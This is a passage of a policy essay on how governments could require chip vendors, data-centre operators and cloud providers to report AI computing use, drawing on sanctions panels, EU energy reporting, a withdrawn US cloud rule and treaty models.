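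A duty on foundries would recover part of this. If a designer outside the agreement used TSMC, TSMC would have to report that designer's chips, but the duty would not help with a designer that used a foundry in its own country. A monitoring body could also get information from the companies that make chipmaking machines, because a few of them, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, supply many of the most important ones. Their records of which factories have which machines, and of the maintenance they carry out there, would let the body estimate the most that a foundry could produce. The real output could be much lower, and the body would not know who had bought the chips or where they were.

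## What data-centre operators and cloud providers could be made to report

A vendor's sales records can show that 10,000 chips went to a country, but not how anyone used them. To learn that, a monitoring body would need records from the data-centre operator, which runs the building, and the cloud provider, which rents out the computing power. Both already keep detailed records to run the equipment and bill customers.

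A data-centre operator knows the site's address, how much electricity it can draw and how much it uses. If the operator owns the servers, it also knows which chips are in which rack. A cloud provider knows the name its customer gave, how the customer pays, and how many chips the customer rented for how many hours. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are often both operator and cloud provider. But a cloud provider may also install its own servers in another company's building. The building's operator then supplies power, cooling and guards, and may never look inside the locked cages that hold the provider's servers.

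The landlord of a shared data centre can get only a rough idea of a tenant's equipment from its electricity use. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a tenant using a steady 2 megawatts could be running about 1,600 of these chips, but it could also be running thousands of ordinary servers. The tenant would therefore have to list its chips, and the landlord could confirm only the tenant's name and power use.

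Similarly, when a cloud provider sells capacity in bulk to a reseller, only the reseller knows who uses the chips. Companies that train models in their own data centres, as Google and Meta do, have no outside provider that could report on them.

### What a cloud provider can see of a customer's work

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what providers record, based on interviews with six commercial providers and the privacy policies of several more. It is two years old, but the kinds of record it describes are basic to the business and have probably changed little.

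| Record | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the system running | Only by making the work less efficient |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Only by making the work less efficient |
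| Code, training data and the model itself | No | Not applicable |

The billing record is the most useful record for a monitoring body, because the customer can't easily alter it and it sets an upper limit on how much computing the customer did. The provider calculates this limit by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the rental time. Actual use is lower, since no customer keeps its chips fully busy. Counters inside the chips can give a closer estimate if the provider has access to them.

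A provider can often also recognise a large training run without reading any code. Thousands of chips run at a steady load for weeks. They exchange data with each other in a regular pattern but send little to the internet, whereas a model answering users' questions has to send its answers out.

In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, software that used such signals distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify, especially if the customers tried to disguise them. Even 95 per cent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are training runs it must report, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six flagged jobs would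 not need reporting.

The provider normally cannot see a customer's code or data, so it can't tell whether the customer trained a model on viral genetic sequences or tested it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers and install all the software themselves, so the provider can observe even less, although it still controls the network.

Confidential computing may eventually let cloud providers report more. The chip hides the customer's code and data from the provider but issues a signed statement about them, for example that a particular test ran and gave a particular result. Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had yet fully proved these techniques in commercial use. For now, a reporting duty on cloud providers could produce good evidence of who used how much computing power, some evidence of whether they were training a model, and almost no evidence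 of what the model can do.

### Five duties

A workable law would need to cover five things. The table combines features of several published designs.

| Duty | Who would file | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Operator | Address, power capacity, tenants | Before opening, and after any change |
| Inventory | Owner of the chips | Type, number, identifiers, location, connections between chips | At least every 90 days |
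| Know-your-customer check | Cloud provider and its resellers | Customer's identity, real owner and source of payment | Before any large rental |
| Report of a very large training run | Cloud provider and developer, separately | Chips, dates, expected and actual FLOP | Before the start and at the end |
| Answer to a specific request | Any of them | The records that the request names | By a stated deadline |

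The inventory follows the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the draft, each country would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction.

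The advance notice partly makes up for the slow register. Chips that arrive the day after a country files may not appear on the register for three months. With 14 days' notice, the body would already have a date and a destination, and could ask about the chips if nobody declared them on arrival.

A shell company with genuine papers and a hidden owner can pass know-your-customer checks, just as it can register a ship. But there are far fewer customers to check. A provider might need to investigate only the handful that rent thousands of chips, and it could afford to investigate them as thoroughly as a bank does a high-risk client. A cloud provider is also likely to outlast its customers. If a shell company that rented chips dissolves, as the owner of the ship Ji Yuan did, the provider will still have the billing records, as long as the law requires it to keep them.

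With two separate reports on a training run, the monitoring body could check one against the other. Heim and colleagues propose a version of this in which the customer tells the provider what it plans to run, and the provider compares the plan with the actual use. If a customer claimed to be training several small models but all its chips exchanged data for nine months, it would have to explain the discrepancy.

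The last duty is to answer requests for information that the forms leave out. A request could be for the rental dates and payment details of one named customer, for example, which the provider could supply from its billing system.

### Where the published designs disagree

The designs differ most on the size below which a data centre needs no monitoring. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly by RAND Corporation researchers, considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A third proposal, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), would first set aside computing power that could not support a large training run, then check the rest.

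The gap between 16 chips and thousands exists largely because the designs would have to police different things. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft estimates that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that figure, which is slow enough to discourage cheating. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need roughly two centuries, and there would be little point in registering them.

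A low threshold also covers sites that are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A body that could not find most of the small sites would rely on their owners' honesty, much as a sanctions panel does.

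A threshold of several hundred chips seems reasonable for an agreement concerned with runs of around 10²⁶ FLOP. It could be set in kilowatts, because every operator knows how much power its building can supply, even if it doesn't know what its tenants have installed. A threshold of 500 kilowatts would correspond to about 400 H100s.

The designs also differ on how much the body should learn about a training run. The draft treaty would require governments to report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The report would include all the training code and data, which the body's staff could examine under supervision. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Heim and colleagues would leave most of the information with the provider, which could report to the authorities only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

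The first approach would reveal far more, but companies would have to show their most valuable secrets to inspectors from a rival power. The second is easier for companies to accept, but the provider decides what is suspicious, and it may be reluctant to report a customer who pays it tens of millions of dollars. A compromise would be to report the chips, dates and FLOP used in every very large run. The provider would have no discretion, and the developer would not have to disclose any code.

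Baker and colleagues doubt that reports can be enough. They treat a company's declaration as a claim that needs checking, and also ask how states could discover computing that nobody has declared. They describe six kinds of check:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that tap the network cables between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
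- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Each could in principle detect a breach on its own. The three that depend on people could start fairly soon, but according to the paper, the technical ones are likely to remain open to evasion until substantial further research is done. In the meantime, compulsory reports would at least give whistleblowers and inspectors a definite statement to contradict.

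Companies that own both the chips and the model are a problem for any design that relies on cloud providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested that large technology companies might keep the same records about their own use, but left the question for further study. Heim and colleagues go further, arguing that a company should not escape oversight by calling its use internal, and that companies with close financial ties to their provider need extra outside scrutiny because both gain if the model is finished quickly. In these cases the provider's report is not independent of the developer's, so the monitoring body would have to compare it with chip vendors' sales, electricity records or inspectors' findings.

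### One training run and five providers

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The following example uses the same threshold.

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about as fast as an H100, and training uses 40 per cent of this capacity on average. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4), so they take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

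If one provider supplied all the chips, its records would show the run reaching the threshold after 289 days, when training finished. If the provider counted the capacity rented instead of the work done, the total would pass 10²⁶ after 116 days, leaving almost six months to ask questions before training ended. Counting capacity would overstate the computing done by customers with idle chips, but they could show their actual use.

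Now suppose the developer rents 2,000 chips from each of five providers. Each provider sees 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5 × 10²⁵ by the capacity measure, so none of them has anything to report on either measure.

Heim and colleagues think that splitting a run in this way would be hard. They argue that the next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it with each one, and few companies can supply enough chips. This argument is good for a developer that wants to go far beyond the threshold, but much weaker for one that wants only to reach it, since that developer could use two providers for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each.

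A lower reporting threshold would help. If providers had to report every customer that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, all five would report the developer, and it would have to use at least a hundred providers to avoid being reported. Providers would also report many more ordinary customers, since 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The monitoring body would then have to work out which reports described the same customer. Suppose the developer tried to hide the connection by using four company names, and the body received these invented reports.

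| Provider | Customer | Who paid | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alder Research | Alder Research | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| B | Alder Research | Alder Research | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| C | Birch Analytics | Alder Research | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| D | Cedar Labs | Cedar Labs | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| E | Dover Data | Dover Data | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Adding up the reports by customer gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alder Research. Adding them up by payer includes Birch Analytics and gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is still below the threshold. Cedar Labs and Dover Data have no visible link to the others. But all five rentals were for 2,000 chips from 1 March to 15 December, which would give the body a reason to send each provider a specific request for its records of data traffic.

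Those records should show whether the five clusters trained one model, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to it. Providers measure the data that enters and leaves their clusters, and sometimes charge for it. If the five clusters sent each other large amounts of data throughout the nine months, they were probably training the same model, and their combined compute would be 10²⁶ FLOP. No single provider could have worked this out, and the five could not easily have pooled their customer data, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other.

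The body could also be wrong. Unrelated companies might rent similar clusters on the same day because a new chip had just gone on sale. The pooled reports would therefore justify further questions rather than an accusation.

A developer could avoid most of the traffic by using the providers in turn. It would rent all 10,000 chips from the first provider for 58 days, move the partly trained model to the second, and so on. Each provider would again see 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would move only four times. But each provider would also see a customer computing at a rate that would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate as well as the total.

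A threshold based on rate can also be too high. Biden's order separately required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, if its network was fast enough. Reaching that rate would take 100,000 of the chips in the example, so the order would not have covered the developer's cluster even if all 10,000 chips had been in one building.

The example assumes that five distant clusters train as efficiently as one, which makes evasion look easier than it would be. Exchanging updates over long distances slows training, so the run would probably take longer than 289 days or need more chips. Newer methods that exchange updates less often reduce this slowdown and also leave less traffic for a provider to notice.

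### Europe's energy reports

The European Union already requires data centres to report, though for environmental reasons. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, and Heim and colleagues, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year on matters such as energy consumption, water use, waste heat and renewable energy. By the estimate above, a data centre with about 400 H100s would have to report.

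In the first round of EU reporting, about 770 data centres submitted data, approximately 36 per cent of those that should have. These figures are from the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, which summarises the *First Technical Report* (2025) that EY prepared for the European Commission. Companies answered a larger share of the Libya panel's letters, 53 per cent according to its 2024 report, although they had no legal duty to do so.

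The comparison is a little unfair to the EU scheme, because the scheme was new and filling in a form about water and waste heat takes more work than answering one letter. The 36 per cent response rate is also uncertain, because it depends on the consultants' estimate of more than 2,000 eligible data centres. The rate would be 51 per cent if there were 1,500 and 26 per cent if there were 3,000.

According to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*, no country could give full information on the number of data centres within its borders. A government that doesn't know which data centres exist cannot send reminders to those that fail to report. An AI monitoring body would need a list that did not depend on operators coming forward. It could compile one from grid connections, building permits and the delivery addresses in chip vendors' reports.

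The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a more sustainable internet, knew of no consequences for failing to report. This apparent lack of consequences is probably the main reason for the poor result, since the companies that the EU's AI Office questioned in 2026 risked large fines and reportedly all answered. But it doesn't explain the differences between countries. No operators reported in Czechia, and only about one in six did in Ireland, which has one of the largest data-centre industries in the EU. National administration may also have mattered, as the Irish Examiner's headline suggests.

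An AI monitoring body would learn little from even a complete set of these reports. EUDCA, the European data-centre operators' association, lists four types of data, covering the site, its energy use and sustainability, its computing equipment, and its data traffic. None is about the operators' customers. Operators must report equipment only if it was installed after 6 June 2024, so older machines can stay out of the record. A count of AI chips would face the same problem when it began.

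The European Commission publishes most of the figures only as totals for many data centres, on an online dashboard. It plans to use the reports to rate data centres and to start work on minimum standards. The ratings could improve the response rate, because operators who want customers to see a good rating will have a reason to report. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) was still commenting on how to revise the forms in December 2025, when it responded to the consultants' second report.

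An AI monitoring body could build on the scheme, which already has an address list, power figures and an annual reporting routine. Adding a line for the number and type of AI chips would be a small change. The power figures could also help to check the chip inventory. If an operator declared 400 chips but its site drew enough power for 4,000, the body should ask what else was running there.

### The American cloud proposal

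The United States came closer to a duty designed for AI. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. Providers would have had to identify their foreign customers, and the government could have restricted access for foreigners who used American cloud services for cyberattacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the rule with existing customer checks in other industries.

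Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a law firm's summary, explains that this duty would have applied when a provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction. Knowledge included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs.

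The split run would still have been hard to detect with this test, because a provider that rented out 2,000 chips and saw 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have had no reason to suspect that four other providers were doing the same. The rule also covered only foreign customers, so the government would have had no provider records to compare with the reports American developers were to make of their own large training runs.

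The proposal carried civil and criminal penalties. It also required providers, among other things, to undergo internal and outside audits and get government approval for their identification programmes, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The law firm called the definition of cloud services "expansive" because it included companies that only run proxy servers or look up internet addresses. Critics had already objected that identifying every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues supported checks on very large AI customers, but their proposal was much narrower.

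The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as neither enacted nor finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's order that January. The customer checks could have survived the change of president because the proposal also rested on an order from the end of Trump's first term, but the AI reporting came from Biden's order. Nobody has explained publicly why the department went no further, and objections to the rule's breadth may have mattered as much as the election.

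Part of the idea has returned through the export rule of November 2026, which requires chip vendors to ask how a data centre checks its customers. This puts pressure on providers but does not require them to report to the government. The rule is aimed at Chinese access to computing power, so it would not cover a training run by a customer from anywhere else.

### Eighty-two bitcoin miners

A reporting duty can also fail because the government imposed it in the wrong way. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, began a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. Miners run warehouses full of specialised computers, so the survey was close to what an AI monitoring body would want from data centres. It covered 82 companies (Rowe, 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*).

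The agency had a reasonable case. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental organisation, pointed out that the industry was growing fast in states such as Texas and Georgia without reporting standards, so utilities and grid operators lacked the information they needed to plan.

But US agencies normally have to publish a proposed survey and take comments on it before making it compulsory. On 24 January the EIA asked the White House budget office for emergency permission to skip this step, and the office agreed. Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued on 22 February. Their lawyers argued in NCLA's *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al* that the agency had not shown that following the normal procedure would harm the public. The miners also called the survey invasive, but its legal weakness was procedural.

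The court quickly granted a 14-day delay to the deadline for answers. The agency suspended the survey and settled the case on 1 March, 37 days after it had asked for permission. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) described the terms as very favourable to the miners. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency had agreed to withdraw the survey. Under the settlement, the agency could propose a new one, but it had to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as the ordinary procedure requires.

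The court never decided whether the government could make miners disclose their electricity use, so the case is weak evidence that American courts would reject a reporting duty for data centres. It is better evidence that the duty should be drafted before an AI emergency. A government that waited would be tempted to take the same shortcut, and a single company with good lawyers could stop the reports within weeks.

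In the settlement, the EIA also agreed to destroy all the data it had already received, as a spokesperson confirmed in Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*. The miners that had answered promptly had done the work for nothing, and if the agency sends them another emergency survey, they will have good reason to wait and see whether somebody sues.

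## Who could enforce the duty, and where it would fail

A single lawsuit ended the American survey of bitcoin miners, and one government's vote closed the UN panel on North Korea after almost fifteen years. An AI monitoring body could also be shut down, which would make its legal right to answers useless.

### How the North Korea panel ended

For fourteen years the Council unanimously renewed the panel's yearly mandate. The sanctions themselves had no end date, but before the 2024 renewal Russia proposed requiring the Council to renew them every year as well, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). China wanted the sanctions committee to endorse each panel report before the Council received it. Because the committee works by consensus, any member could then have held up a report.

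The United States, which drafted the resolution, accepted neither proposal. It did agree to make the midterm report confidential and to have the Council consider by April 2025 whether the sanctions were still appropriate. On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

Russia's representative said that the sanctions had lost touch with reality and that the panel spread biased information. The American representative said that the panel had begun in the past year to report on Russia's own violations. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024) records that South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia's objection to open-ended sanctions was real, and China shared it. But closing the panel did not shorten the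 sanctions and only removed the people who reported on them, which makes the American explanation more convincing.

The North Korea panel, which by then had eight experts, closed on 30 April. Davenport (2024) pointed out in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* that the committee carried on and states still had to apply the sanctions. Fifty countries called for monitoring to continue, but NK News reported in *Momentum to replace UN panel on North Korea sanctions has fizzled* (2024) that the attempt to find a replacement inside the UN had largely failed within three months.

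Other panels are equally exposed to a veto. The Council renewed the Sudan panel for a year in March 2025 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining (United Nations' *Security Council Renews Sudan Sanctions Panel for One Year* (2025)), and either could have closed it by voting no. Several members wanted the panel's term to match that of the sanctions.

A government can also weaken a panel without closing it. NK Pro's *UN Panel of Experts*, based on interviews with former members, reports that China led an effort to cut the maximum length of the North Korea panel's 2020 midterm report from 20,000 words to 8,000. The panel's coordinator, Eric Penton-Voak, had to step down in 2023 because the Western permanent members disagreed with China and Russia about his role (NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations*).

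### A Security Council decision

The Council could order every Member State to make its chip vendors, data-centre operators and cloud providers report. It has given similar orders before, requiring all states in 2001 to make financing terrorism a crime and in 2004 to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Such a decision needs no ratification and binds governments that would never have signed a treaty. But the Council must first find a threat to international peace, and at least nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour.

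A company that stayed silent would face a penalty from its home state. If the home state did nothing, only the Security Council could penalise the state, and any permanent member could veto that. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, are both permanent members, so either could veto the decision to create the duty or any later penalty against itself.

A veto can also protect a monitoring body. A decision without an end date stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any permanent member can veto that, which is why the North Korea sanctions outlived the panel. The Council used the same principle for Iran in 2015, when it lifted its sanctions on condition that they would return after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could then veto their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025, and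 the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September (United Nations).

The Iran panel came back with them, at least on paper. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia and China held that the three countries had not validly triggered the mechanism and that the committee and panel had therefore not returned. In March 2026 the two countries tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee, but lost eleven to two in a procedural vote, where the veto does not apply (The Express Tribune, 2026). Six months later the committee still had no chair and the panel had no experts (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing on leaders for its other committees in 2026 (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council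 in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026).

An AI monitoring body created in this way would therefore need a director who could hire staff without the Council's consent and a budget that no single member could hold up, as well as an open-ended mandate.

Taiwan, home to TSMC, is another large gap because it is not a UN member. It has chosen to follow UN sanctions in the past, but the UN could not hold it to a reporting duty, and China would almost certainly veto a resolution that treated it as a state.

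### A treaty carried out by national law

Under a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, each government would write the duty into its own law and punish its own companies for breaking it. The other members could press a government that failed to do so, and suspend its vote or its access to shared data. No member would have a veto unless the treaty gave it one.

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, so thirty years later it is still not in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, and got it in about four years. An AI treaty should copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule. It could then start without the United States or China, although it would lack the records of Nvidia or Huawei and would monitor only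 a small part of the world's AI chips.

The duty would not apply in countries that do not join the treaty, and it would have no practical effect in members that never pass the law to implement it. Taiwan, which has a large chemical industry but is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, would probably be outside this treaty too. Members can leave, usually after a short notice period. Treaties are also slow to negotiate. Governments spent more than a decade on the ban on chemical weapons, while a generation of AI chips lasts only a few years.

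### Parallel laws in a few countries

The third route is for the home states of the main suppliers to pass similar reporting laws and agree to share the reported information, which would avoid both the Council and a worldwide treaty. The obvious candidates are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

Tax authorities already work this way. In 2010 the United States passed a law that imposed a 30 per cent tax on certain American payments to foreign banks that would not report their American customers. Other governments then agreed on a common standard, and more than a hundred countries and territories now make their banks report foreign account holders and exchange the information every year. The system works without the United States, which never joined, but foreigners' accounts in American banks are less visible.

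A coalition has also replaced the North Korea panel. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and five European states in the EU or NATO, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024, six months after the panel closed. They did not need a Council vote, but the team has no power to compel anyone. It draws on public sources and what the eleven governments know. Before publishing *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), MSMT notified 35 countries of its findings and gave them a chance to reply.

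Its report estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Korean labourers work abroad. China accounts for 20,000 to 70,000 and Russia for 15,000 to 30,000, so about 98 per cent of the workers are in two countries outside the coalition. The upper estimate for China is three and a half times the lower one. An AI coalition would likewise have precise counts for its own members but only wide guesses for China.

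Working outside the UN reduces a monitor's legitimacy. North Korea called the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). It would have attacked any monitor, but the UN panel's reports were signed by Chinese and Russian experts. The eleven governments behind the MSMT seem to agree that something is missing, since their *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) urged the Security Council to restore the panel to its former strength.

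Penalties would come fastest under this route, because each government would act under its own law against companies that need its licences. Taiwan could take part, since its officials can make practical arrangements with governments that do not recognise it as a state. The weak point is the United States, home of Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud providers. If it withdrew, TSMC and the memory makers would still report their deliveries, so the remaining governments could estimate how many chips existed, but they would lose most of the buyers' names.

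| Route | Who punishes a silent company | Who is left out | Which single government could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council decision | Its home state, or nobody if a veto protects that state | Taiwan | Any of the five permanent members |
| Treaty | Its home state, under pressure from other members | Countries that do not join, and members without the necessary law | None, unless the treaty requires its ratification, but without the United States or China it would cover far fewer chips |
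| Parallel laws | Its home state | China and its chip makers | The United States, for most of the value |

These routes are not exclusive. Parallel laws could start first, and a treaty could later take them over.

### Borrowing an American court

An international body that cannot compel evidence itself might try to have a US court do so. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets a federal district court order a person in its district to hand over documents or testify "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal". The tribunal or any interested person can request the order. Nvidia, AMD and Google have their headquarters in California, and Amazon and Microsoft in Washington state, so two or three courts could in theory order most of the main suppliers to hand over records.

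A dispute between the chip makers AMD and Intel set the outer limit of this power. AMD had complained about Intel to the European Commission's competition directorate and asked a Californian court for Intel's documents. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a "tribunal" need not be a court and that the directorate qualified, as McDermott Will & Emery's *Supreme Court Limits Section 1782 Discovery* explains. The Court also held that the proceeding need only be in reasonable contemplation. But the statute allows courts to order disclosure without requiring them to, and the lower court then refused AMD's request, partly because the Commission had said it did not want the documents.

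The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed Section 1782 in *ZF Automotive U. S., Inc. v. Luxshare, Ltd* (2022). It ruled unanimously that the statute covers neither a private commercial arbitration in Germany nor a panel of arbitrators hearing a Russian investor's claim against Lithuania under a treaty between the two countries. A body qualifies only if it decides cases and exercises governmental authority that the states concerned meant to give it. Two years later a federal appeals court applied this test and excluded an arbitration under the World Bank's investment centre, noting that the parties had chosen and paid the arbitrators (Wolters Kluwer's *No Section 1782 Discovery for ICSID Arbitrations Says Second Circuit*).

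A sanctions panel would almost certainly fail this test. Governments created it and pay for it, but it makes no rulings. An AI monitoring body that only collected reports would fail for the same reason. A monitoring body would be much more likely to pass if it had a standing chamber of judges, paid from its budget and empowered by treaty to rule that a company or state had broken the rules. No court has decided such a case.

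An AI monitoring body could also obtain records indirectly, because evidence lawfully obtained for one proceeding may be used in another unless the judge forbids it. A foreign competition court could obtain a cloud provider's records, and a government that was a party to the case could pass them on. A judge who knew that the records named a company's customers would probably forbid this.

Even a tribunal that clearly qualifies may wait a long time and receive only part of what it needs. The Gambia is suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice. On 8 June 2020 it asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to order Facebook to hand over material it had removed from accounts linked to Myanmar's officials. The court ruled almost eighteen months later, on 3 December 2021, in *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc* (2021). Facebook had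 by then agreed to hand over public posts, but the judge held that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, forbade it to disclose private ones.

The same Act covers companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, so it would protect the code and data of a cloud provider's customers. It is much less strict about records such as names and billing details. An AI monitoring body would mostly want those records, so the Act would obstruct it less than it obstructed The Gambia.

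Foreign secrecy laws may be less of an obstacle than they seem. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the argument that a judge must first find out whether documents held by a US law firm could be obtained abroad from the firm's client (Freshfields' *Law firms take notice* (2026)). But using US courts to compel disclosure works only in one dispute at a time, only on people and companies within the courts' reach, and only as long as Congress does not amend or repeal the statute. It could help with a specific request, but it could not be used to obtain monthly declarations.

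### The case for leaving it voluntary

While The Gambia was in court, Facebook was voluntarily giving documents to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for future criminal trials. By the time of the judgment, the company had provided about 1.5 million pages in thirteen deliveries.

That is the best argument against a binding duty, but there are others. A voluntary arrangement can begin as soon as two parties agree to it. The eleven governments of the MSMT were publishing reports while diplomats were still regretting the loss of the panel. A voluntary arrangement also needs no treaty, so no senate can block it by refusing ratification, and it can include companies whose governments would never join any such arrangement.

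People also speak more freely when they are not making a legal statement. An engineer at a cloud provider may tell an investigator by phone that a customer's traffic looks odd. If the law made her employer answerable for every word, a lawyer would draft the reply and leave that out. Protecting people who report can encourage them to come forward. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential, voluntary scheme through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes. NASA removes the names before the aviation regulator sees anything, and the regulator normally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A compulsory scheme would have received far fewer reports of near misses.

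The risk to a company's reputation can partly substitute for a penalty. Banks and insurers read panel reports, and governments work hard to keep their companies out of them. One former panel member told NK Pro that almost every UN member, including South Korea, questioned the panel's work when its own nationals or companies appeared in a case. A large AI company has more to lose from bad publicity than a shipping agent does.

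Finally, companies may treat a legal minimum as a maximum. A company that used to send whatever seemed useful may send only the eight required fields, and may stop taking calls.

Most of these points hold only for companies that have nothing to hide and a reputation to protect. The three private recipients who knew most about the Billions No. 18 had no public reputation to lose, and a shell company can dissolve before the press reports on it. A former panel member thought that being mentioned in the panel's reports had not deterred smuggling in Chinese waters, even among known offenders.

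Some willing companies cannot lawfully cooperate. Facebook told the judge that the privacy law barred it from releasing the private messages even if it wished to, and the banks that held Libyan money were bound by secrecy laws. A binding duty both permits and requires such companies to disclose. This is the hardest argument for advocates of voluntary cooperation to answer, because it concerns the companies they rely on.

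Answers written by lawyers are a problem mainly when the questions are broad. A company that must state how many chips it delivered to which buyer in March has little room to be vague.

Combining the duty with a confidential channel can also limit the loss of candour. American law requires airlines to report accidents to the authorities immediately, and NASA's confidential reporting scheme has run alongside that requirement for half a century. An AI monitoring body could do the same, with compulsory declarations of chips and a separate office that took confidential warnings and had no power to punish.

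### Secrets, appeals and false answers

Companies will hand over customer lists only if they trust the recipient, and the leaks from the Iran panel show how quickly trust is lost. For an AI monitoring body the risk is partly commercial, since an analyst who saw all of Nvidia's deliveries in a month could guess its revenue before investors did. Staff should therefore hold no shares in the companies that report to the body. They would also have immunity as international officials, so the director must be able to lift it, as the head of the chemical weapons organisation can after a serious breach. It would be safer for the body to hold only coded chip identifiers and leave the customers' names with the home states.

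A company also needs somewhere to object. Under a treaty or parallel laws it can go to its own courts, which can already narrow a demand for documents. The Council has a poorer record of hearing objections. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, because he had not been able to learn the case against him or defend himself. The Council created an ombudsperson the next year to hear requests from people on that list. If the Council imposed a reporting duty without any right of appeal, courts could annul the measures that implement it for the same reason.

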